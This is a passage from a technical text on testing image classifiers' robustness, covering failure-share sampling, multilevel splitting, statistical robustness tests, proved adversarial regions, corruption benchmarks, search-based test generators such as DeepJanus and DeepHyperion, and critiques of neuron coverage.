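The simplest estimate comes from drawing $N$ perturbed versions of the image, running the network on each and dividing the number of errors by $N$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this estimate $\hat{p}$ can be from the true share $p$:

$$P\left(|\hat{p} - p| \geq t\right) \leq 2e^{-2Nt^2}$$

With 10,000 draws, the estimate is within 0.014 of the true share with at least 95% confidence. The guarantee assumes only that the draws are independent and come from the stated distribution. It holds for a network of any size, and the tester needs only the predicted labels.

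An error of 0.014 is small for a failure share of 20% but far too large for a share of one in a million. If no failures appear, the tester can use the same rule as for seed images, which puts the upper limit on the share at about 3 divided by the number of draws. With 100 draws per image and no failures, the share could still be as high as about 3%. Measuring a share of $p$ with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about $100/p$ draws, which is 100 million for a share of one in a million.

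### Estimating rare failures by splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates a very small failure probability by breaking it into a product of larger probabilities. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2019). Zhang and colleagues describe the method as especially useful when the failure share is very low. It requires the network's class scores but not its weights.

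Suppose the linear classifier faces uniform noise with a limit of 0.3, the customary one for MNIST. The standard deviation of the margin is now 0.097, and the failure share is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, or one in eight million. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 noisy images and sort them by margin. About 100 of them will have a margin below 0.38, which becomes the first level.
2. Discard the other 900 and refill the set with copies of the 100 that remain.
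3. Change each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the margin back above the level. The rule for accepting steps must also preserve the original noise distribution, so that the copies end up as fresh samples of noise below that level.
4. Set the next level where 10% of the new set lies below it, and repeat until the level would be at or below zero.

For this classifier, the levels are about 0.38, 0.27, 0.20, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.04. In the last set, about 12% of the images have a margin below zero. The estimate is the product of all the shares, $0.1^6 \times 0.12 = 1.2 \times 10^{-7}$.

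With 20 small steps per copy, the procedure takes about 121,000 runs of the network. If the copies were fully independent by the end of each round, the standard error would be about 25% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need over 130 million runs to reach the same standard error.

Real copies are never fully independent, so the true error is larger. The method also relies on the margin to guide samples towards failure. If a small failing region lies in an area where the margin is otherwise high, the early rounds may discard every sample near it, and the estimate will be too low without warning. A tester can repeat the procedure with different random seeds and more steps per copy, and distrust an estimate that keeps changing. Zhang and colleagues mention later estimators that need fewer runs but also use gradients, which requires white-box access.

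### Testing against a tolerated share

Often the tester only needs to know whether the failure share is below some tolerated level. Huang and colleagues call a network ε-weakened robust at an image if it correctly classifies more than 1 − ε of the neighbourhood. Their ε is a tolerated failure share rather than a perturbation limit, so it is written τ here. They prove that deciding this exactly is PP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems, so they use a statistical test.

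The test draws $N$ points uniformly from the neighbourhood and passes the image if the share of correct predictions exceeds a threshold slightly above 1 − τ. The gap between the threshold and 1 − τ is meant to keep the chance of passing a bad neighbourhood below a chosen β. For a large sample, the threshold should be

$$1 - \tau + z\sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{N}}$$

where $z$ is 3.09 for β = 0.001. The formula that Huang and colleagues print has $\tau(1-\tau)/\sqrt{N}$ in place of the square root, which makes the gap far too small. With τ = 0.01 and their default error rates of 0.001, the printed rule takes 891 samples and passes an image with up to seven failures. An image with a failure share of exactly 1% would then pass about a third of the time, not once in a thousand. An exact binomial calculation allows no failures at all in 891 samples.

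The mistake matters mainly for borderline images, since an image with a failure share of 2% would pass the printed rule only about 0.3% of the time, so the broad findings probably stand. On a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, a verifier could usually prove robustness only for limits below two grey levels, but 70% of the images passed the test for a failure share below 0.1% at a limit of 18.5 grey levels. For a ResNet-18, more than 90% of the test images passed with a tolerance of 1% at a limit of 12.75 grey levels, where attacks succeed on almost any ordinarily trained network.

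The test is also quick. For the ResNet-18 and a tolerance of 0.1%, it took 3.3 seconds per image on average, while the verifier took about 50 minutes. But the verifier was trying to prove that no failure existed, so the comparison shows how much less time it takes to answer the statistical question, not that sampling can replace a proof.

Huang and colleagues also search for the largest perturbation limit at which an image passes, by repeatedly halving the range as in a search for the critical ε. This assumes that the failure share never falls as the limit grows, but it can fall when a larger neighbourhood adds mostly correct inputs, as with the RegNetX images that have a failure at the centre and few around it. Testing a handful of limits in steps avoids the assumption but takes more runs.

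### Weak and strong images

In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) use neighbour accuracy to identify images with very fragile surroundings. Neighbour accuracy is the share of correct predictions among an image and a random sample of its perturbed versions, so it is close to one minus the failure share. They call an image weak if its neighbour accuracy is below 0.75 (or 0.5 in a stricter version) and strong otherwise.

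They used slightly rotated and shifted copies as the perturbed versions, but the method works with any distribution of perturbations. They tested three network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was around 90%, 42% of the test images were weak at the 0.75 cut-off and 20% at the 0.5 cut-off. The networks therefore often misclassified perturbed versions of many images that they had classified correctly.

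Neighbour accuracy, the share of an image's perturbed versions that the network classifies correctly, was estimated from 50 versions per image. If the true value is 0.75, the estimate has a standard error of about six percentage points, so an image near the cut-off between "weak" and "strong" can get a different label from one sample to the next. The labels are more reliable for images well away from the cut-off.

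Whether an image was weak depended partly on the dataset and partly on the network. Neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between any two of the three networks for 60% of CIFAR-10 images, 76% of Fashion-MNIST images and 81% of SVHN images. As with the critical ε, a list of weak images from one network is therefore only a starting point for testing another.

Measuring neighbour accuracy requires the correct label, which a system in use does not have. Zhong and colleagues therefore built two detectors, both called DeepRobust, that flag weak images without it. The black-box version makes 15 perturbed copies and measures how much the predictions agree. If $q_i$ is the share of predictions for class $i$, the score is

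$$\lambda = \sum_i q_i^2$$

If the network classifies nine of the 15 copies as "bird" and six as "airplane", λ is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If all 15 predictions agree, λ is 1. The tester sets the cut-off for λ using images with known labels.

The white-box version feeds the outputs of the next-to-last layer to a small second network trained to tell weak images from strong ones. It needs the original training data but no perturbed copies of the new image. This can work because weak images tend to lie nearer to other classes in that layer.

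The F1 score combines the share of flagged images that are weak with the share of weak images that a detector finds. At the 0.75 cut-off, the average F1 was 96.5% for the black-box detector and 76.9% for the white-box one. At 0.5, the averages fell to 72.9% and 61.1%. Flagging images on which the network had low confidence worked much worse. On one CIFAR-10 network with about 5,070 weak test images, this method found 1,218, while the black-box detector found 4,714.

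The black-box detector can miss weak images because λ measures whether the network's predictions agree, not whether they are correct. If the network classifies all 15 copies of a bird image as "airplane", λ is 1 and the detector rates the image as strong. The detector's high scores show that this was uncommon for rotated and shifted images. A tester who uses a different kind of perturbation has to check the detector again on labelled images.

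### How training changes the average failure share

Zhang and colleagues built PRBench to compare training methods by what they call probabilistic robustness, which is one minus the failure share. The benchmark covers 229 trained networks across ten designs and seven datasets, including MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. It applies 100 random perturbations to each test image, with size limits from 8/255 to 0.12 for most datasets and from 0.3 to 0.45 for MNIST. The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise.

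| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average correct share at 8/255 | Average correct share at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% |

AutoAttack broke every image for the ordinary network, yet the average failure share at the same limit was only 2.4%.

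Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training reduces the failure share as a side effect, and does so better than training on random noise. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. The hybrid method supports this view because it is a form of adversarial training. It runs several PGD attacks on each training image and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest area in which every input fails. It took 160 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 30 for PGD training and three for ordinary training.

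The conclusion depends heavily on which images are counted. The last two columns include only images that the network classified correctly without noise, so they leave out the 16% that the PGD network misclassified. If those images count as failures, the PGD network's correct share at 8/255 is 0.8383 × 0.9963, or 83.5%, compared with 92.6% for the ordinary network and 93.3% for the noise-trained one. At 0.12, the PGD network is ahead again, with 79.5% against 66.4% for the noise-trained network and 44.6% for the ordinary one. In a product exposed only to mild noise, the noise-trained network would make the fewest errors overall.

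Leaving out misclassified images is a defensible way to isolate the effect of noise, and Zhang and colleagues changed another group's code to do so. But they do not seem to apply the rule everywhere. They report that the PGD network's correct share at 8/255 was 11.4 points higher on training images than on test images. If the test figure were 99.63%, the training figure would be 111%, so the gap must have been calculated on a different set of images.

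PRBench also reports the percentage of images with a failure share of at most 1%, which was 98.01% for the PGD network at 8/255. With 100 draws per image, an image passes if it fails at most once. An image with a true failure share of 3% would pass about 19% of the time, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many images have a true failure share of at most 1%.

*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* uses a coarser measure, an upper bound on the error over the whole dataset. The bound is the smallest value that the error stays below in 95% of random draws of Gaussian noise. For classifiers, the error is the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The MNIST experiment tested a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 images. Without noise, the network's accuracy was 97.9%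 and its Brier score was 0.0137.

The noise strength σ is relative to how much each pixel normally varies. According to a curve fitted to the results, the bound reached twice the noise-free error at σ = 0.153 with noise on every pixel, and at σ = 0.465 with noise on a random quarter of them. At those points, the sparse noise had about 1.5 times the L2 length of the full noise, so again the size of the noise alone does not determine the damage. However, the Brier score also rises when the network becomes less confident without changing its answer, and the average does not show which images are responsible. A tester can use the bound to detect that a network degrades quickly, but still needs failure shares to find the fragile regions.

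### From failing points to proved regions

Sampling can estimate how much of a neighbourhood fails, but it cannot outline the part that does. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, use a verifier to do this. Instead of proving that every point in a region is safe, the verifier proves that the network gives every point the same wrong label. Their method, PARADE, starts from failures that an attack has found and works inwards:

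1. Run the attack many times near one image, aiming at one wrong class, and collect the successful examples.
2. Draw a box around them by taking the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The box will usually contain some correctly classified points too.
3. Ask the verifier for a linear lower bound on how far the wrong class's score exceeds every other score. If the bound is positive throughout the box, stop.
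4. Otherwise, shrink the box so that it cuts away the part where the bound is most negative, while keeping the total width over all pixels as large as possible. Return to step 3.

PARADE shrinks each pixel's range separately, so it can fix a few pixels at a single value and leave the others free to vary. Shrinking every range by the same amount is simpler, but it needlessly narrows the ranges of pixels that hardly matter. Dimitrov and colleagues tried both approaches on the first 100 test images, with three MNIST and two CIFAR-10 networks. The attack succeeded on 194 combinations of an image and a wrong class. PARADE found a provable region of more than 1,000 adversarial images for 193 of them, and uniform shrinking did so for 141.

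The proved regions contain a huge number of adversarial images but fill only a tiny fraction of the neighbourhood. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, the median region contained about $10^{573}$ adversarial images and took about two minutes to find. The attack could change each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 0.008, or two grey levels, in either direction. That leaves five possible levels per value, so the neighbourhood contains about $10^{2147}$ images. If the count of adversarial images refers to images with ordinary grey levels, the region fills about $10^{-1574}$ of the neighbourhood.

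The linear classifier shows why this happens. With a limit of 0.1, a box in which every pixel moves between 0.032 and 0.1 in the harmful direction contains only failures. Each pixel can vary by 17 grey levels inside the box, yet the box takes up about $10^{-367}$ of the neighbourhood, because a random change has to fall in the most harmful third or so of its range for all 784 pixels. The total failure share is below $10^{-50}$ but still far larger than $10^{-367}$, since most failing inputs lie outside this box. A region proved to contain only failures therefore gives a lower bound on the failure share under uniform noise, but the bound is usually too low to be useful.

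A proved region is useful because the failure inside it survives small changes. Dimitrov and colleagues tested this against randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. They measured how far an adversarial example could move before the smoothed network's wrong answer was no longer guaranteed. The midpoints of the proved boxes could move two to six times as far as the average single adversarial example.

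When a region has been checked only by sampling, a high average failure rate does not show that failures begin as close to the original image as the region's edge suggests. Dimitrov and colleagues built 24 regions of rotated, scaled and sheared MNIST digits in which, on average, 95.5% of the samples were adversarial. They then sampled the corner of each region nearest to the original image, covering a tenth of the region's range in each direction. In 14 of the regions, less than half of the corner was adversarial, and in nine of those 14 they found no failures in the corner.

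A proved region is only as reliable as the verifier that proved it. A box may also cover only a small part of a slanted failing region. Dimitrov and colleagues offer a version with slanted sides that contains the original box but takes longer to compute. They name scale as the main obstacle, since the verifiers they rely on do not yet handle networks for full-size photographs.

### Testing several regions together

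The attack on those five networks found 194 combinations for only 109 images, which shows that one image can have several failing regions. A whole test involves many more neighbourhoods, and conclusions about each one do not automatically justify a conclusion about all of them together.

Suppose a tester wants to show that the failure share is below 1% around each of 100 images. For one image, 299 draws without a failure are enough for 95% confidence. But if all 100 images had a failure share of exactly 1%, about five of them would pass this test by chance. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5%, the tester can divide the 5% by 100 and test each image at 0.05%. That takes 757 draws without a failure per image, about two and a half times as many. The calculation holds even if the neighbourhoods overlap or the tester reuses the same noise patterns for every image, because the chance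 of any false pass is never more than the sum of the individual chances.

The tester can reduce the number of runs by pooling the neighbourhoods. For each draw, the tester picks one of the 100 images at random and perturbs it. If 299 such draws produce no failures, the average failure share over the 100 neighbourhoods is below 1% with 95% confidence. This takes 299 runs instead of 75,700, but one image could still fail almost every time while the other 99 never do. Pooling is therefore suitable for a first check. If failures appear, the tester can keep dividing the images into smaller groups and sampling each group to find the fragile ones.

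A verifier can also check several nearly identical images with the same label at once, by proving robustness for one box that encloses all their neighbourhoods. Bounds get looser as the box grows, so this often gives no answer, and the tester then has to split the box. Dimitrov and colleagues split regions for the same reason when testing rotation and scaling. They shrink and prove each piece separately, then add up the sizes.

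Grouping results by class can expose faults that clean accuracy does not show. Huang and colleagues trained an MNIST network after removing 90% of the images of the digit 5 from both the training and the test data. Its clean accuracy was 98.66%, close to the 98.97% of a normally trained copy. They measured how much noise the network could withstand before the failure share exceeded 2%, using 100 images of each digit. On average, it withstood the least noise on images of the digit 5.

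## Testing with visible changes such as blur, rotation and altered handwriting

Small perturbation limits exclude most of the changes that images undergo in use. Adding 20 grey levels to every value of a CIFAR-10 image makes it only slightly brighter, but the resulting L∞ distance of 20/255 and L2 distance of 4.3 are far beyond the usual limits. Tests with visible changes therefore specify the type and strength of a change instead of its distance from the original image.

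### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption is a non-adversarial change such as blur, noise or fog, usually graded by severity. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published the best-known collection for small photographs, CIFAR-10-C, in 2019. They applied 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, producing 750,000 corrupted images. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital processing such as JPEG compression. Norman Mu and Justin Gilmer published a similar collection for handwritten digits, MNIST-C, the same year. Its 15 corruptions include rotation, shear and stray lines. The published images have one strength per corruption, but testers can use the code to generate other strengths.

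The usual score is the plain average of the accuracies. If $a_{c,s}$ is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then with 15 corruptions and five severities

$$\text{mean accuracy} = \frac{1}{15 \times 5}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} a_{c,s}$$

An average of 80% could come from a network with 80% accuracy on every corruption, or from one with 85% on 14 of them and 10% on fog. The second network would be unusable outdoors, so a tester needs the 15 separate results as well as the average.

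Severity levels are not comparable across corruptions. Level 3 fog may be much harder to see through than level 3 blur, and a plain average of error rates gives more influence to the corruptions that cause the most errors. For their larger ImageNet benchmark, Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided a network's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an older network, on the same corruption before averaging. A network scores 0.5 on a corruption if its error is 30% and AlexNet's is 60%, or if its error is 10% and AlexNet's is 20%.

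The corruptions are public, so a developer can also train on them. A network trained on blurred and foggy images will probably score well on the same blur and fog, but that score does not show how it handles changes that were not in its training data. A tester should find out which changes the developer used in training and report those results separately.

### Why combinations need their own tests

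An image can undergo several changes at once, as when a camera is out of focus on a foggy day. *TestifAI* gives the example of a lane detector that handles fog and motion blur separately but fails when they occur together. The number of combinations grows quickly. Three changes at six levels each, including level 0 for no change, give 6³ = 216 settings. One leaves the image unchanged, 15 apply a single change, 75 apply two and 125 apply all three. If the order of the changes matters, the total rises to 916.

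The tool described in the paper is meant to predict the results for three or more changes from the results for one and two. The simplest prediction assumes that the changes affect accuracy independently. Suppose that scaling, contrast and blur, each at a chosen level, reduce accuracy to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 when applied alone. The predicted accuracy with all three is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

The true figure could be higher or lower. If the 30% of images that fail under blur include all those that fail under the other two changes, the accuracy with all three changes is 0.7. If no image fails under more than one change, the failures add up to 60%, and the accuracy is 0.4. Both figures assume that an image classified correctly under each change alone is also classified correctly under all three together. When this assumption is wrong, as with the lane detector, the accuracy can fall below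 0.4.

The tool can test for independence by comparing the measured accuracies for pairs of changes with the products of the accuracies for single changes. If $r$ is the predicted accuracy for a setting, $\hat r$ the measured one and $N$ the number of images, it adds up

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\hat r - r)^2}{r(1-r)/N}$$

over the settings. Each term should average about 1 if the changes are independent. For a prediction of 0.72 and a measurement of 0.66 on 1,000 images, the term is about 18, which is strong evidence against independence. With 10,000 images, even a gap of one percentage point gives a term of about 5, so a large test can reject independence because of differences too small to matter.

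Multiplying raw accuracies also counts the network's ordinary errors more than once. One network in the experiments, an object detector for street scenes, has a clean accuracy of 82.2%. If three changes had no effect, the predicted accuracy under all three would still be 0.822³, or 55.5%. The tester can avoid this by dividing each single-change accuracy by the clean accuracy, then multiplying the product of these ratios by the clean accuracy.

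### Predicting the untested combinations

When changes interact, the tool uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits the results with yes-or-no questions such as "is blur above level 2?". The forest is trained on results from settings with at most two changes. Each training example records the severity levels and whether the network classified one altered image correctly. The forest estimates the accuracy for untested settings. A tester can also get the average accuracy over a range of settings, such as all those with zoom above level 2.

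The experiments used five classifiers, including networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 98.4% and was tested with changes in brightness, zoom and motion blur. For CIFAR-10, the changes were shot noise, brightness and JPEG compression. Over 90% of the estimates were within ten percentage points of the accuracy measured by running all the tests. The reported error for averages over groups of settings was less than 7%.

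That figure makes the tool look slightly more accurate than it is, because the average covers 216 settings, of which 91 were measured and only 125 were predicted. The hardest query covered the 27 settings with all three changes at level 3 or above. None of these were in the forest's training data, and the error reached 10.9 percentage points for one of the classifiers. A forest is also likely to overestimate accuracy in such settings, because its predictions are averages of measured results. If three strong changes reduce accuracy more than any measured pair does, the forest cannot predict an accuracy that low.

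Running all 216 settings on 10,000 images takes 2.16 million runs of the network. Leaving out the settings that combine three changes avoids 58% of these runs. The tool avoids more by testing images in batches of 100 and stopping once the estimates settle. This brought the total reduction to between 61.6% and 83% for four of the five classifiers, while the language classifier stayed at 58%. Stopping early makes each estimate less precise. If testing stops after 400 images for a setting, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points.

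The savings grow with the number of changes. Four changes at six levels give 1,296 settings, of which only 171 have at most two changes. For a fixed number of measured settings, starting with single changes and pairs gave better predictions than choosing settings at random. Adding some settings with three changes improved the predictions further, so a tester who suspects a three-way interaction should measure a few of the harshest combinations directly.

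Combinatorial interaction testing, an older method from software engineering, uses even fewer settings, chosen so that every pair of levels from two different changes occurs together at least once. For three changes at six levels each, 36 settings are enough if each setting varies all three changes. This is a quick way to look for a combination that breaks the network, but it does not estimate the accuracy at the other 180 settings.

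### Changing the strokes of a digit

Corruptions apply the same operation to every image, whereas a search can adapt the change to the network. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) describes DeepJanus, a test input generator that searches for pairs of similar inputs where the network classifies one correctly and misclassifies the other. The network's decision boundary runs between the two inputs in each pair.

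For MNIST, DeepJanus traces the outline of a digit with Bézier curves, smooth curves whose shape depends on a few control points. It moves a point to bend the stroke, then converts the curves back into a 28-by-28 image. The result usually looks like handwriting because the program moves strokes rather than changing individual pixels.

The search starts with correctly classified digits. It makes two copies of each and slightly alters one. In every round it alters one member of each selected pair, runs the network and keeps the better pairs. Two scores decide which pairs are better:

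- The first rewards pairs that differ from those already saved and whose two members are close together.
- The second uses the margin of each image, which is the probability of the correct class minus the highest other probability. The program multiplies the two margins and prefers a small positive product to a large one. A pair with margins of 0.9 and 0.2 has a product of 0.18, and if the second margin drops to 0.05, the product drops to 0.045. The product turns negative once one image is right and the other wrong, and the pair has then reached the boundary.

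DeepJanus saves a new boundary pair if it is far enough from every pair already saved. If the new pair is too close to a saved one, the program keeps only the pair whose members are more alike. This stops the search from collecting many versions of the same failure.

Riccio and Tonella trained the same network design twice. With ordinary settings its clean accuracy was 99.11%, and with a learning rate a thousand times smaller it was 84.34%. They asked people recruited online to read 90 misclassified digits from each network. People recognised the original digit in 69 of the stronger network's images and 82 of the weaker network's. In another survey, two people compared each pair of images, one from each network. When they agreed on which was easier to read, it was the weaker network's image 95% of the time.

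The stronger network, which has over 99% clean accuracy, therefore tends to fail on harder digits. Even so, 69 of the 90 failures found (77%) were on readable digits that a person would not have got wrong.

They also propose a single number for comparing networks, the average L2 distance between the boundary images and a digit in a standard font. It was 10.60 for the stronger network and 10.33 for the weaker one. The difference was statistically significant over ten runs, but it was less than 3%, even though the networks' clean accuracies differ by 15 percentage points. Any handwritten digit is far from the font version, which probably hides much of the effect. The number is unlikely to separate two networks with similar clean accuracy, and the pairs themselves are more useful to a developer.

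### Maps of failures

A list of boundary pairs shows individual failures, but the tester still has to work out what they have in common. *DEEPHYPERION* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) makes this easier by sorting failures on a two-dimensional map during the search. Each axis is a feature that a person can recognise, such as the boldness of a stroke, and each cell covers a narrow range of both features.

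To choose the features, three of the researchers first looked at MNIST digits and described how the images varied, which produced four candidates. They then rated 630 digits and looked for a formula that matched their ratings.

| Feature | Formula | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Boldness | number of pixels brighter than 127 | 0.67 |
| Discontinuity | total distance between separate parts of the digit | 0.90 |
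| Rotation | slope of a straight line fitted to the digit's pixels | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | average angle of the curves | 0.05 |

The researchers dropped smoothness because even they often disagreed about it and no formula captured it. The correlation between measured rotation and human judgment is also modest, so some images on a map will be in cells that don't match what a person sees.

The search, called DeepHyperion, changes digits in the same way as DeepJanus. It picks a filled cell at random, alters the digit stored there and measures the new digit's features to find its cell. It stores the new digit in that cell if the cell is empty or holds a digit with a higher margin. Because the program picks cells at random instead of always starting from the worst failure, it keeps exploring unusual combinations of features. At the end, each filled cell holds the digit that the network misclassified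 most clearly or, if it misclassified none in that cell, the one it came closest to misclassifying.

Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with DeepJanus and with DLFuzz, which alters pixels directly. Each tool ran 30 times for one hour, starting from images of the digit 5. The table shows the average number of misclassified images each tool found per run.

| Search | Misclassified images |
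|---|---|
| DeepHyperion, rotation and boldness | 7,292 |
| DeepHyperion, discontinuity and boldness | 2,658 |
| DeepHyperion, rotation and discontinuity | 1,163 |
| DLFuzz | 111 |
| DeepJanus | 43 |

The counts exaggerate the difference from DeepJanus, which discards pairs that resemble ones it has already saved. It is fairer to count the separate cells that contain a failure. DeepHyperion filled more than 100 of these on every map, more than either of the other tools. But only DeepHyperion was built to fill these cells, so the comparison mainly shows that it works as designed.

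The maps also show where failures cluster. Thin digits failed very often when they leaned left or had broken strokes. Bold fives failed when part of the stroke closed into a loop, which made them look like a 6 or a 9. A developer can respond by, for example, collecting more thin, left-leaning digits for training.

Zohdinasab and colleagues marked a cell as high-risk only if the digits generated for it had a failure rate above 80% and a lower confidence limit above 65%. With a 95% Wilson interval, a cell in which every digit failed would need at least eight digits to qualify. This rule protects against small samples, but DeepHyperion builds new digits from those that came closest to failing. An 80% failure rate in a cell therefore does not mean that the network misreads 80% of real handwriting with those features.

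### Editing photographs by description

Bézier curves work for digits, but no comparably simple set of curves can describe a bird or a street. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an image generator to edit photographs. The tester starts with a written requirement and images on which the network meets it. One of the paper's requirements for a driving network is that the car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within ten metres ahead in the same lane. The network should follow this rule whatever the other vehicle's colour.

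The tester lists such irrelevant features in a tree that runs from general to specific. The vehicle in front has a type and a colour, and the types include truck, bus and sedan. SeFaR then works in rounds:

1. A diffusion model edits each image according to a text instruction, such as changing the vehicle in front and leaving everything else alone.
2. The network runs on the edited images, and the program records those on which it breaks the requirement.
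3. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, compares each failing image with its original and lists the differences.
4. The program groups descriptions with similar meanings, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and finds the most common groups.
5. The next round edits those specific features by themselves.

The method can find features the tester did not list. In the driving example, the vision-language model picked out teal vehicles, although teal was not in the tree. DeepHyperion cannot do this, because it sorts images only by the features people chose in advance.

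Mozumder and colleagues ran tests on driving images from a simulator, campus images from a NASA rover and photographs of Mars. For each feature, they made ten edits of each of 100 starting images. Automatic checks found that 93.4% of the edited images still met the requirement's conditions. On average, the network broke the requirement in 16.3% of the tests. This average excludes several combinations of a requirement and a feature for which the first round found no failures, so it overestimates the failure rate across all the features they tried.

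The results for single features are more informative. Making the vehicle in front green caused failures in 39.7% of tests, while making it blue caused failures in 11.3% and changing it to a truck in 10.5%. Green trucks caused failures in 25.5%, fewer than green vehicles in general. In tests of a steering rule, changing the lighting caused failures in 29.1%, changing the traffic-light poles in 26.7%, and changing both in 51.3%.

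The two cases give little evidence that combined changes do more harm than their separate effects would suggest, although Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combinations make the network more vulnerable. Every starting image passed, so if lighting and poles acted independently, the failure rate for both together would be 1 − 0.709 × 0.733, or 48%. The measured rate is only slightly higher. For the green truck, independence predicts 46%, far above the measured 25.5%. The lighting and poles case still shows that a network can fail more than half the time under two changes that should not matter.

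Replacing the whole background had a much larger effect. For three of the driving rules, the network passed only 36.3%, 14.4% and 9.7% of these tests. Because such an edit redraws most of the picture, the network may be reacting to traces left by the image generator instead of the new scenery. A tester can check this by using the generator to reproduce each image unchanged. If the network also fails on many of those copies, the new background is not the main cause of the failures.

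SeFaR has not been tried on small datasets, and its editing instructions suit images with visible detail. The photographs in its experiments were at least 480 pixels wide, while CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. For small images, simple corruptions and stroke changes take less computation, and the tester knows exactly what changed.

### Neuron coverage and DeepXplore

In all these searches, the tester has to decide when to stop. In ordinary software testing, this decision is often based on code coverage, the share of program lines that ran at least once during the tests, because a line that never ran could contain any fault. A neural network runs nearly all its code on every image, so code coverage is close to 100% after one test and doesn't help the tester decide.

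Neuron coverage is the share of a network's internal units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana introduced it in 2017 with DeepXplore, a tool that uses several networks trained for the same task. DeepXplore starts with an image on which the networks agree and follows the gradient to change it, trying both to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a unit that no test has activated yet. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the tool does not need a label, but it misses errors where all the networks give the same wrong answer.

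In the two-pixel network used to explain verification, tests can reach full neuron coverage and still miss a failure. With a threshold of zero, the image (0.9, 0.2) gives 100% coverage on its own, because it activates both internal units, with outputs of 0.7 and 0.1. The network classifies it correctly, with a margin of 0.6. The image (0.68, 0.48), a slightly brightened version of (0.6, 0.4), activates the same two units, with outputs of 0.2 and 0.16, but the network misclassifies it, with a margin of −0.02. A tester who stopped at full coverage would have no reason to try this second image.

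*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) lists many later, finer measures. One splits each unit's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts outputs beyond the expected range, and surprise coverage measures how far the network's internal activity on a test input is from its activity on the training images. Splitting the range would distinguish the two images above, but counting each unit's sections separately still ignores which values occur together, and a failure often depends on the combination.

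### Does higher coverage find more failures?

There is some reason to use coverage. Failures found so far give no information about behaviour that the tests never triggered, and a coverage measure at least directs the search towards it. It also needs no correct labels, which are expensive. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and describes two main uses. A generator can keep altered images that raise coverage and alter them again, and a tester with many unlabelled images can label only those that add coverage. Both uses assume that higher coverage makes tests more likely to find errors.

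The evidence that higher neuron coverage makes a test set better is weak. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this assumption in 2020 by adding a term to existing attacks that rewarded higher coverage. The resulting test sets found fewer failures, looked less natural and pushed the networks' predictions towards a few classes. Ranking CIFAR-10 inputs by how many new units they activate did no better than chance. *TestifAI* also concludes that tests with higher coverage do not necessarily find errors at a higher rate.

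Kim and colleagues say that input domain coverage, which measures how many combinations of learned image features the tests include, correlates strongly with fault detection. However, a larger test set usually has higher coverage and also finds more failures, so a tester has to compare test sets of equal size to separate the effect of coverage from that of size. Guo and colleagues still list the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge.

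Another defence is that early measures were crude and better ones will work. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a good measure and proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which meets all eight. NLC uses how widely each unit's output varies across the tests (its variance) and how pairs of units in a layer vary together, rather than a threshold. It outperformed earlier measures in their experiments.

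Kim and colleagues object that adding tests can lower NLC. Suppose two images give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, a variance of 100. Adding images with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the images with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, all four images count and the score is 62.5. If they come last, the program ignores them and the score is 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%.

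NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell whether a score is high enough to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that it may still help a generator look for new kinds of input. They are less convinced by the experiments behind it, which assumed that a more varied test set must have higher coverage. A measure that rises with variety may not rise with the number of faults the tests expose. Some of these critics helped develop surprise coverage, a competing measure, but anyone can check the example with four numbers.

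### Deciding when to stop

A tester can define coverage by the changes tested, for example by listing the corruptions, severity levels and combinations. On a feature map, the number of filled cells also indicates coverage. An empty cell may mean that the search did not reach it or that no digit can have those features, so the tester should try to make digits for some empty cells by hand.

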